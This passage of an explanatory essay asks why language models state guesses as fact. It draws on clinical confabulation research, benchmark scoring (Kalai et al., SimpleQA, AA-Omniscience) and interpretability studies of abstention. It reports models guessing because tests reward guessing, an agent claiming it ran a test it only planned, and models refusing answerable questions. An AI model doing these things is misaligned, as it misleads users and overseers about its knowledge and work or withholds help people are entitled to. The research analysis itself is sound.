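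To test this link, his group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target stopped appearing where they expected. Across all the patients, disorientation was closely related to this trouble switching, but not to other cognitive measures. In another experiment, healthy people did a very difficult version of the picture task and made more false positives after taking L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine.

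If Schnider is right, the check is itself a product of prediction. An expected reward that fails to arrive is a prediction error, so a brain that registers such errors has a signal it can use to mark some of its memories as out of date. Prediction and monitoring would then be parts of one system, and treating them as competing explanations of confabulation would be misleading.

### Do confabulating patients fail tests of source memory?

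Schnider argues that his task is quite different from the ordinary source-memory tests it resembles, in which people say whether they met an item in the first or second part of an experiment. Those tests require conscious effort, mainly activate a different brain region (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex), and don't predict who will act on false memories.

Johnson's own research supports him on this last point. In 1997, she and two colleagues found that a confabulating patient was no worse at reality monitoring than patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate. The *Psychiatric Times* review adds that among people with Alzheimer's disease, those with worse source monitoring didn't confabulate more. Poor source monitoring therefore doesn't seem enough to cause confabulation, though it could still contribute.

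Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, studied three patients who confabulated after an aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, and reached a different conclusion. The patients showed the pattern that Schnider had found on his picture task. But when the researchers tested their memory for when they had encountered something, they found no sign that older memories were intruding into the present.

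The researchers also tested reality monitoring, using words that the patients had either heard or only imagined. According to *Discover* magazine, the patients did well except that they claimed to have heard many of the imagined words. Patients with the same kind of aneurysm who didn't confabulate didn't make this error. Turner and her co-authors argue that confusion about time can't explain this, and that confabulating patients have a more general problem identifying sources.

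Schnider's theory can partly accommodate the result. He thinks that after filtering a thought, the brain stores it again, marked as real or as fantasy. If the filter fails, a passing thought gets the same mark as a real event, and the patient may later remember it as something that happened. In his experience, confabulating patients sometimes recall things they have only talked about as though they had lived through them. This part of his theory conflicts with the source-monitoring framework, in which memories carry no such marks.

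The lack of confusion about time is harder for him to explain. He could reply that saying when something happened is a deliberate judgement about the past, which his filter doesn't make. But the more source tests he sets aside, the more his theory depends on the picture task and extinction tests. Three patients are too few to settle the matter, and Johnson's contrary result came from only one confabulating patient.

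Dalla Barba and La Corte doubt that anyone could verify a memory like "Last night I had dinner at the restaurant" in 200 to 300 milliseconds. This objection doesn't fully apply to Schnider's account, in which the filter acts before the person has recognised the memory's content and so doesn't verify it. But it isn't clear how the brain could judge a memory irrelevant before recognising it, and Schnider lists what makes a memory count as real among the open questions. Dalla Barba and La Corte also object that Schnider's experiments last minutes, while patients confabulate about events from years ago.

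Schnider says explicitly that his theory has a narrow scope. Only a fairly small proportion of patients who give false answers in conversation fail his task, and only a minority of people with the typical injury stay confused about reality for long.

### Accepting unrelated falsehoods

These studies mostly concern personal memories or lists of items from an experiment. Language models' errors more often concern general knowledge, so the most relevant clinical study may be one that used the "Moses illusion", in which a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah.

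*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) asked patients and healthy people to judge statements of this sort. Because the statements supplied the content, participants mostly had to check it rather than search their memories for it. The researchers varied how closely the false part was related to the truth. Moses is close to Noah, since both are major figures in the Old Testament. Other false parts had nothing to do with the right answer.

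All the groups were more likely to accept falsehoods that were closely related to the truth. Patients accepted these more often than healthy people did, whether or not they confabulated, but only the confabulating patients accepted unrelated falsehoods unusually often. Noticing that Moses has replaced Noah in the story of the ark takes a careful comparison, while an unrelated name should simply seem wrong. The result therefore suggests that the confabulating patients lacked an early, coarse check. This fits the idea of a faulty feeling of rightness better than it fits Schnider's filter, because the story of the ark has nothing to do with the patient's present.

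*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar failure in confabulating patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which includes much of the area Schnider studies. These patients accepted highly implausible statements about their own lives.

Yet such patients are less prone than healthy people to some false memories. Healthy people who hear "hill", "valley" and "range" often think they also heard "mountain", but patients with damage to this region make that mistake less often. One explanation is that the damage weakens both the general knowledge that brings "mountain" to mind and the check on what comes to mind. If so, producing false content and accepting it are separable, but one injury can affect both.

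The best evidence that remembering and checking are separable comes from comparing patients with different brain injuries. McCormick and her co-authors know of no equivalent of confabulation in patients with damage to the hippocampus, who may have lost most of their personal memories. Some patients with frontal damage store new information normally but act on false memories. These theories differ on what the frontal region does, and there may be several checks that work at different speeds on different kinds of content. In all of them except Dalla Barba's, a person can have the raw material of memory but be unable to reject what doesn't belong.

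### The argument applied to language models

The argument for a failed check in language models has four steps:

1. A useful model has to produce text that it hasn't copied. It couldn't otherwise summarise a report, plan a holiday or write a program.
2. When the model lacks a fact, the same ability produces a plausible substitute. This is no more a malfunction than picturing the spy's document in flames.
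3. The harm comes from stating the substitute as fact, which the model does because nothing separates it from content with real support.
4. Developers could therefore add or strengthen a check and leave the model's ability to generate text alone.

The third step risks being true by definition. Fabrication means stating unsupported content as fact, so we could describe any fabrication as a missing check. The argument explains fabrication only if it includes the claims that a model contains, or could contain, information that distinguishes supported from unsupported content, and that using this information would reduce fabrication without making the model much less useful. Experiments on models can test both claims, whereas studies of patients show only that brains can work this way.

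The argument does help explain why most patients don't invent an answer about Princess Lolita, while models have often answered such questions. The name probably brings nothing to mind for most patients, so they have nothing to check and can say they don't know even if their check is faulty. The fault appeared in the Moses study, which supplied the false content. A language model always has a candidate answer, because some continuation is always the most likely, so it needs a check even on questions where a patient can do without one.

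Under this explanation, the generator is again part of the cause. A model fabricates an answer about Princess Lolita because it produces a candidate answer to every question and doesn't reject this one. Changing either behavior could prevent the error.

### What counts as a source for a model

A language model perceives no events in the human sense, but its output can still have different origins. Suppose a chatbot says that someone's birthday is 3 May. The date could have come from any of the following:

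| Source | How the model got the date | What a good answer would make clear |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The user mentioned it earlier | That the user supplied it |
| A retrieved document | A search tool fetched a page that gives it | Which page gives it |
| An often-repeated fact | The training text gave it many times | The date, with no hedging needed |
| An inference | The user wrote on 4 May that the person turned 40 yesterday | The date and the reasoning |
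| A guess | The model knows only what dates look like | That the model doesn't know |

Only the guess would be a fabrication if the model stated it as fact. The other sources can also lead to false statements, since users lie, web pages contain errors and training text repeats misconceptions. Someone who correctly remembers reading about an alien invasion in a tabloid still has to decide whether to believe the story. Source monitoring can show how much support a claim has, and sometimes how reliable that support is likely to be, but it can't establish that the claim is true.

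The rows of the table can also overlap. A model computes one set of probabilities from its weights and its context together, and both may favour the same date. In practice, we can define the source by what would change the answer. The date depended on the retrieved page if deleting the page changes it, and it came from the weights if it stays the same whatever the context says. Even then, we would need to know whether the weights hold a fact about this person or only the general form of dates.

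In people with Alzheimer's disease, stored knowledge can override a source. The *Psychiatric Times* review describes patients who are supposed to remember an altered fairy tale, such as "Goldilocks and the Four Bears", but often retell it with three bears. A language model makes a similar mistake when it answers from its pretraining instead of a supplied document. The answer isn't a fabrication if what the model learned has real support, but checking where the content came from could catch the mistake.

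A model may not need to identify the source of general knowledge. Few people remember where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, but they only need to know that they have learned it. Similarly, a model asked for a stranger's birthday most needs a way to tell facts it has learned from ones it hasn't. This is closer to recognising an item as familiar than to attributing it to a source.

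This seriously weakens the comparison with confabulating patients, who mostly keep that ability but can no longer tell which of their memories belong to the occasion they have in mind. Their errors are closer to a model's errors about context, such as when a model working as an agent reports having run a test that it only planned to run. The agent has confused something it generated with something that happened, much like the patients who claimed to have heard words they had only imagined.

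Schnider's filter has an even narrower counterpart in language models. If a chatbot names last year's champion as the current one, its answer is outdated rather than fabricated, because the training text supports it. Schnider's theory therefore has the most precise experimental evidence but is the least relevant to made-up books and court cases.

### A check that was never there

Patients who confabulate had a working check until injury or illness damaged it, but a language model may never have had one. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, regardless of who wrote it or what evidence they had, so there is no obvious reason for a record of sources to develop unless it improves predictions. It might improve them, because people who know a subject write differently from people who are guessing. But we can't assume that models developed such a check just because people have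 one.

Calling a model's fabrications a "failure" of monitoring is somewhat misleading if the model never had a check that could fail. Doctors can say what a patient is missing by comparing her with her earlier self or with healthy people, but a model has no healthy state to compare with. We can say at most that it would fabricate less with a check than without one.

The objection is weaker against the practical side of the argument, because people aren't born with a mature check either. Johnson explained at a 2017 meeting that reality monitoring improves through childhood as frontal brain functions develop (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Sorting Out What is Real*, 2017). A system can therefore acquire a check that it lacked at first. But children have a brain that evolved for the purpose and spend years finding out that some of their beliefs were wrong, so their example doesn't show that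 a language model could learn the check from text.

McCormick and her co-authors note that confabulation can fade over time, and they wonder whether some patients still have the false memories but have learned to mistrust them. If this conjecture is right, an adult who has lost the check can compensate by learning when she tends to be wrong, even if the check never recovers. A model could perhaps learn the same thing, whether or not it ever had such a check.

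One of Schnider's patients found the second run of the picture task so suspicious that he denied that any picture had been repeated. He made no false positives but also recognised nothing. When the researchers explained that correct recognitions would count as well, his false positives returned. He had changed his standard, but his ability to tell which pictures had been repeated was just as poor as before. A model that learned only to abstain more often would likewise change its standard without getting better at telling which of its answers were fabricated.

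A check is also limited by the information it uses. If a model spreads its probability over 365 birthdays, a check could use that spread to identify a guess. But a check that used only the spread would miss the confident errors that Guo and Li's proof describes. To catch those, it would need other evidence, from elsewhere in the network or from outside it.

A model may fabricate because it lacks the clues that would identify a guess, or because it has them but applies too lax a standard. The source-monitoring framework allows for both. The first problem requires better information about what the model knows, and the second requires a reason for the model to be stricter. People, at least, become stricter when they expect a mistake to have bad consequences for them.

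## The case that models guess because guessing is rewarded

A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question will usually guess if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank. She is much more likely to admit she doesn't know if a stranger asks her the way to the hospital. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are "always in exam mode", because the tests developers use to compare them give almost no credit for "I don't know". On this account, a model may well have information that would identify an answer as a guess, but it answers anyway because developers have favoured models that guess.

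### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a stranger's birthday then earns about 0.003 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Over 365 such questions, a model that guesses gains about one point on average and loses no points for the roughly 364 false statements it makes.

Kalai and his co-authors prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, the most likely answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. If one answer on a finite list must be right, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right.

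Developers use test scores to choose training data, network designs and algorithms, so they tend to choose versions that guess, even though the scores don't change a model's weights directly. Reinforcement learning can also train the weights themselves to favor guessing, if it rewards right answers and treats abstentions like errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten evaluations from influential leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even WildBench may score an invented answer above an admission of ignorance, because its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. SWE-bench, a programming test, gives zero both for a faulty repair and for admitting that the model couldn't find a repair.

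Measuring accuracy can favour the less reliable model, as a test of two OpenAI models illustrates. Kalai and his co-authors gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years General Santa Anna was vice president. They ran the test once without mentioning the scoring and once after telling the models that errors would not be penalised.

| Model | Scoring instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
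|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, 13.9 to 12.9. With a note in the question that errors would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly as often as o4-mini and was slightly more accurate.

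These figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had some information about which questions it could answer correctly. Without instructions, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When errors carried no penalty, it answered another 62% of all the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 points. If it did about as well as before on the questions it had already answered, it got only about 9% of the extra ones right. Without that information, it would have done about equally well on both groups.

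### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and his co-authors propose "open rubrics", which tell the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let L be the number of points an error costs. Answering earns p − (1 − p) × L points on average, and abstaining earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p is above a threshold t:

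t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

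The test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error. The researchers used this version in their main experiment because they thought it was easier to understand. At 80% confidence, the model's expected score from answering is 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.75 for abstaining.

Some exams for people already deduct points for errors, but telling a language model the size of the penalty is new. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error could do. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They give no numbers, so they don't settle how sure a model should be before it answers.

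Kalai and his co-authors also want to add these instructions to the main existing tests, instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that does well on a separate hallucination test can still fall in the rankings on most of the leaderboards people look at.

### An experiment with four models

To see whether open rubrics would change what developers prefer, the researchers used SimpleQA to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucination:

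1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the method returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

The table gives the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The paper reports the share of right answers and the score with a penalty of 1, and the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28.

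| Model | Right | Right with the consistency check | Wrong | Wrong with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude's. But it also removed some right answers from all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

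The researchers then repeated the test with open rubrics and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The method now improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But they changed the method for a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless. The model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. The result at zero therefore shows that a method can avoid losing accuracy if it takes the stated penalty into account, not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

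Models also responded to the rubric without the check, abstaining more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the questions right when instructed to guess, up from 37%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have got right. How often a model answers can thus change while its stored knowledge stays the same, as the incentive account predicts.

But the models didn't respond enough to the penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by always answering "I don't know". A negative score at a penalty of 3 means a model gave fewer than three right answers for every wrong one, so less than 75% of its answers were right. Yet the instructions made it worthwhile to answer only when more than 75% sure.

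This is a problem for the simplest version of the incentive account, in which a model has a good estimate of its chances but has learned to ignore it. For such a model, stating the penalty should have been enough to keep its score from falling below zero. The four models must have overestimated their chances or failed to act on good estimates. Right-or-wrong scoring could have contributed to either fault, because it makes answering the best choice whatever the estimate is, so a model gains little by learning to use one.

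The experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training, so it can't show whether practice with stated penalties would remove the overconfidence. It also can't show that changing the main tests would lead developers to build models that fabricate less, only that one method of reducing errors would no longer lower a model's score.

### How often current models answer wrongly instead of abstaining

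*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

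The benchmark reports three main figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which includes wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

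When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, both at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

The top net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard has since risen from 33 in spring 2026 to 54 on 1 November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place. It rose even though version 1.1, released in October, removed questions that had become too easy. That change lowered models' net scores by an average of 2 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

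The lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at its high effort setting. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Its hallucination rate wasn't among the three lowest that the page lists, but we can calculate it:

1. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions.
2. It failed to answer 100 − 68 = 32% correctly.
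3. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%. A similar calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, from its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%, suggests it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones.

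Not all newer models abstain more often. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, was more accurate than Astra.

### Knowledge and willingness to answer

Answering many questions correctly and declining to guess are different abilities. Jackson and co-authors found that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. On an older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon also seems to have less knowledge than the leaders, or at least to answer fewer questions. Its net score wasn't in the top three, so it was at most 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy can't have been much above 48%.

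A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean many errors. At launch, GPT-5 was wrong on about half of all the questions (81% of the 61% it didn't get right). Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of a slightly harder set. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to the 10% of questions that it had declined or answered only partly, it would be right on 78% and still wrong on 22%. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%, even though it made no new errors.

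The rate counts some wrong answers that aren't guesses, although Artificial Analysis describes it as measuring a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The model may have learned a common misconception, or it may be confident in a fact it has stored badly. The grading instructions also count "1.5" as wrong when the right version number is "1.5.0". And because they require just the answer, with no explanation, a model that would normally write "probably 1987, but check this" may write only "1987". The rate is therefore only an approximate measure of fabrication.

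Models may also be much more careful with some kinds of question than with others. Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist, tested 29 models on his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family, made nothing up. Yet GPT-5 at high effort had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience. The biography test covered only one person, and some models may have known the answers. But its result is a reason not to treat a benchmark's hallucination rate as a fixed property of a model.

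We can't determine from the differences between models what causes them. Argon's low rate could come from training that penalized errors or from a better internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly. It could also come from a stricter standard for answering applied to a poor signal, in which case the model would be withholding many right answers. Fable 5.1's 9-point lead over Carbon in accuracy could come from having learned more or from some lucky guesses. Testing both models again with instructions to always guess would help separate these explanations, as it did for GPT-5-mini.

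### Fabrication before any test

Models already fabricate after pretraining, before anyone has scored their answers, which is an obvious objection to the incentive account. Kalai and his co-authors accept this and attribute these early errors to the statistical pressure described in their error theorem. Incentives explain only why later training hasn't removed the errors.

Even if tests stopped rewarding guesses, a pretrained model would still imitate text that seldom admits ignorance, so developers would have to reward abstention.

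The link between public tests and models' behaviour is also mostly an inference. Developers all compete on roughly the same leaderboards, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to about 69%. Shared pressure can't explain this range by itself, so the developers' own choices, or differences in what their models can detect about their own knowledge, must matter too. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, yet when the company's newest models don't answer a question correctly, they still give a wrong answer more than half the time rather than declining to answer. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI decided that accuracy matters more or found that changing the rewards isn't enough.

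Some tests have begun to change. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, that includes an option to decline. In its version of a legal benchmark, work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. But in two other parts of the main index, also worth 15% each, programming or research tasks score zero if they fail a required check, so an agent that reports it couldn't do the task gets the same score as one that submits faulty work. If the incentive account is right, hallucination rates should fall as more of the main tests penalise errors, though developers may also reduce them for other reasons, such as customer complaints.

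Even good tests would not fully prepare a model for ordinary use because, as Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge, users rarely say how sure it should be. A model trained to follow stated penalties would still need to answer a question about a drug dose more cautiously than a pub quiz question, without being told to. The researchers' scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers like "I would guess 1987", which are often more useful than a flat answer or an abstention.

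### What each account predicts

All three accounts predict that models will often be wrong about obscure facts, so such errors don't help us choose between them. The accounts differ in their other predictions.

If prediction itself causes fabrication, it should appear even in systems that nobody has rewarded for answering, such as a model fresh from pretraining. How often it occurs should depend mainly on how well the training data covers a subject. Barros proposes a strong version of this view, in which no reward or check could remove fabrication without also removing the ability to infer or imagine. A model that wrote original and useful reports but never stated its guesses as facts would refute this version.

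If models fabricate because of a weak check, strengthening the mechanism that separates what a model knows from what it doesn't should reduce fabrication, even if the model's knowledge and rewards stay the same. A weak check should also lead models to confuse sources when they have no need to guess. Suppose a model estimates early in a conversation that a shop sells £2 million of goods a year, and later writes, "As you mentioned, your sales are £2 million." The conversation shows where the figure came from, and the model gains no obvious reward from the mistake. The incentive account gives no reason to expect such errors.

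If rewards are the cause, two copies of the same pretrained model should fabricate at very different rates after training with different penalties for wrong answers. Suppose both copies know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would get 4 of the other 40 right by guessing. The copy trained without a penalty always answers, so it gets 64 right and 36 wrong. On the incentive account, the copy trained with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer should learn to abstain on the other 40 questions, leaving it with 60 right and none wrong.

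The monitoring account predicts a different result if the model has no usable signal of what it knows. The penalised copy might still learn to abstain on 40 questions, but it would choose them at random and get about 38 of the rest right and 22 wrong. It would make fewer errors in total, but 36% of its answers would still be false.

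## Whether models register internally that they do not know

A language model's internal state is the set of numbers that pass from layer to layer as it reads a question. Researchers have found several signals in it that separate remembered facts from plausible guesses, but some reflect only whether a subject is familiar, so they can't be used to detect when a model has attached the wrong fact to a familiar person.

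### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four subjects, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One feature responded to both "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to both "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

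These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smallest model declined to answer almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. When they strengthened the feature for known names, the same model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models.

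The features came from versions of the models that had only been pretrained. Learning to predict text therefore gives a network at least a rough signal of which names it has learned about, and post-training seems to connect this signal to refusals.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models decline by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger that suppression, so the model responds that it can't find a sportsman of that name.

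The mechanism misfires on half-familiar names. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had activated the features for familiar names weakly, but enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers weakened those features, the model declined to answer. They had to change features by large amounts to get such effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

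### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model can have a signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. They compiled a list of 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated every other token as the start of an answer. A network gives each token a score, called a logit, before it computes the probabilities. The researchers used these scores to define a margin:

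margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model's most likely answering token is more probable than its most likely abstaining token. One model had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, this means the answering token was about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

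The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of 1,000 questions. Half the questions in each set were unanswerable. In the first set, the unanswerable ones were about unsolved problems or future events. In the second, the accompanying passage didn't contain the answer, and in the third, one of the documents needed to work it out was missing.

They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

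Suppose three answerable questions have margins of 1, 2 and 4, and three unanswerable ones have margins of −2, −1 and 3. The answerable question has the higher margin in 7 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.78. Adding 5 to all six margins would make the model answer every question but leave the AUROC unchanged. AUROC therefore measures how well the signal separates answerable from unanswerable questions, regardless of how strict a standard the model applies to it.

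Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913, with a mean of 0.811. Yet the models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. They also declined about 29% of the answerable ones. Because the two errors were about equally common, a general bias towards guessing can't explain them. With a stricter standard for answering, the models would have answered fewer unanswerable questions but also declined more answerable ones.

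### Early pressure to answer

The components of a network are arranged in layers, and each adds its output to a running total that later layers read. The final margin is therefore roughly a sum of contributions, which the researchers could examine one by one. They gave each candidate component an adjustable gate that could turn its output down, and identified the ones that mattered in three steps:

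1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they pushed every gate open. They called components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting".
3. Starting again from the same settings, they pushed every gate closed. They called components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting".

Commitment-promoting and abstention-promoting components together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The commitment-promoting ones tended to come earlier. Within the first 60–70% of the network, they outnumbered the abstention-promoting ones by more than two to one in every model.

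The margin followed a similar course. On unanswerable questions, contributions towards answering built up until about 80% of the way through, whether the model wrongly answered or correctly declined. When it declined, later contributions swung sharply towards abstaining. When it answered, the build-up continued to about 90%, and the correction after that was too small to reverse it.

Strengthening the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased refusals of answerable ones by almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models had mostly become more reluctant to answer questions of either kind, like Schnider's patient who avoided false positives by recognising nothing.

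The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading, because the method sorts components by whether they help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards answering or abstaining. A component that pushed towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions would count as commitment-promoting. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues found counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, and the AUROC fell by 0.17 on average. Some of these components apparently carry the information that a question has no answer. The idea that early components push towards answering and late ones weakly resist is therefore too simple, although the measured course of the margin doesn't depend on how the components are labelled.

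The researchers also trained a small separate network to decide from these components' contributions whether the model should answer. It decided correctly for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin. A similar network given the contributions of randomly chosen components did about as well as the margin, so the gain came from these particular components. On two sets of questions it was not trained on, the original network beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

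Most of the improvement came from a drop in refusals of answerable questions, from 32.0% to 12.7%. Because half the questions were unanswerable, we can calculate that the share of unanswerable questions let through fell only from about 30% to about 25%. A stricter threshold would have let fewer through but refused more answerable questions.

This study covers questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and Nguyen and colleagues say that it doesn't cover wrong answers to other questions. A model may detect from the wording that a question about the distant future has no known answer, but the wording of a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that predicted wrong answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73, but the same feature was also active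 on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts.

### Errors that rewording corrects

Hazel Kim and colleagues studied wrong answers to answerable questions in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They gave trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without any supporting documents. They also asked each question in 30 other wordings that added no hints, with different instructions and five settings for how the program picks tokens. They then sorted the errors into three groups:

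- An error is a semantic illusion if the model gave the right answer under at least one of these conditions.
- It is expressed uncertainty if the model was never right but admitted doubt at least once.
- It is a confabulation if the model was always wrong and never admitted doubt. The wrong answer may vary.

A correct answer after a mere rewording may mean that the model had the knowledge all along, as the test assumes, or that it guessed luckily. A model picking independently and at random from ten plausible answers would be right at least once in 30 tries about 96% of the time. In the median semantic illusion, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so some of these errors may reflect guessing.

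The researchers labelled the errors twice, once with instructions that only asked for an answer and once with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the invitation to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The invitation removed almost nine in ten confabulations. This suggests that models often have some information about their ignorance that they don't use unless prompted. But a single admission of doubt under any condition was enough to change the label. The table also covers only questions the model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often the invitation made a model withhold a right answer.

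The researchers then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and found that the best type of signal depended on the kind of error. The model's stated doubt was best for detecting expressed uncertainty and worst for detecting confabulations, which contain no stated doubt. Methods that compared the meanings of several answers corrected more semantic illusions than the other two types. Signals from the model's internal state were the best of the three for detecting confabulations, so the network can contain a trace of a problem that doesn't show in its text.

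Detecting an error and correcting it are different tasks. Methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations, possibly because they often failed to supply the particular fact the model lacked.

### Comparing the meanings of several answers

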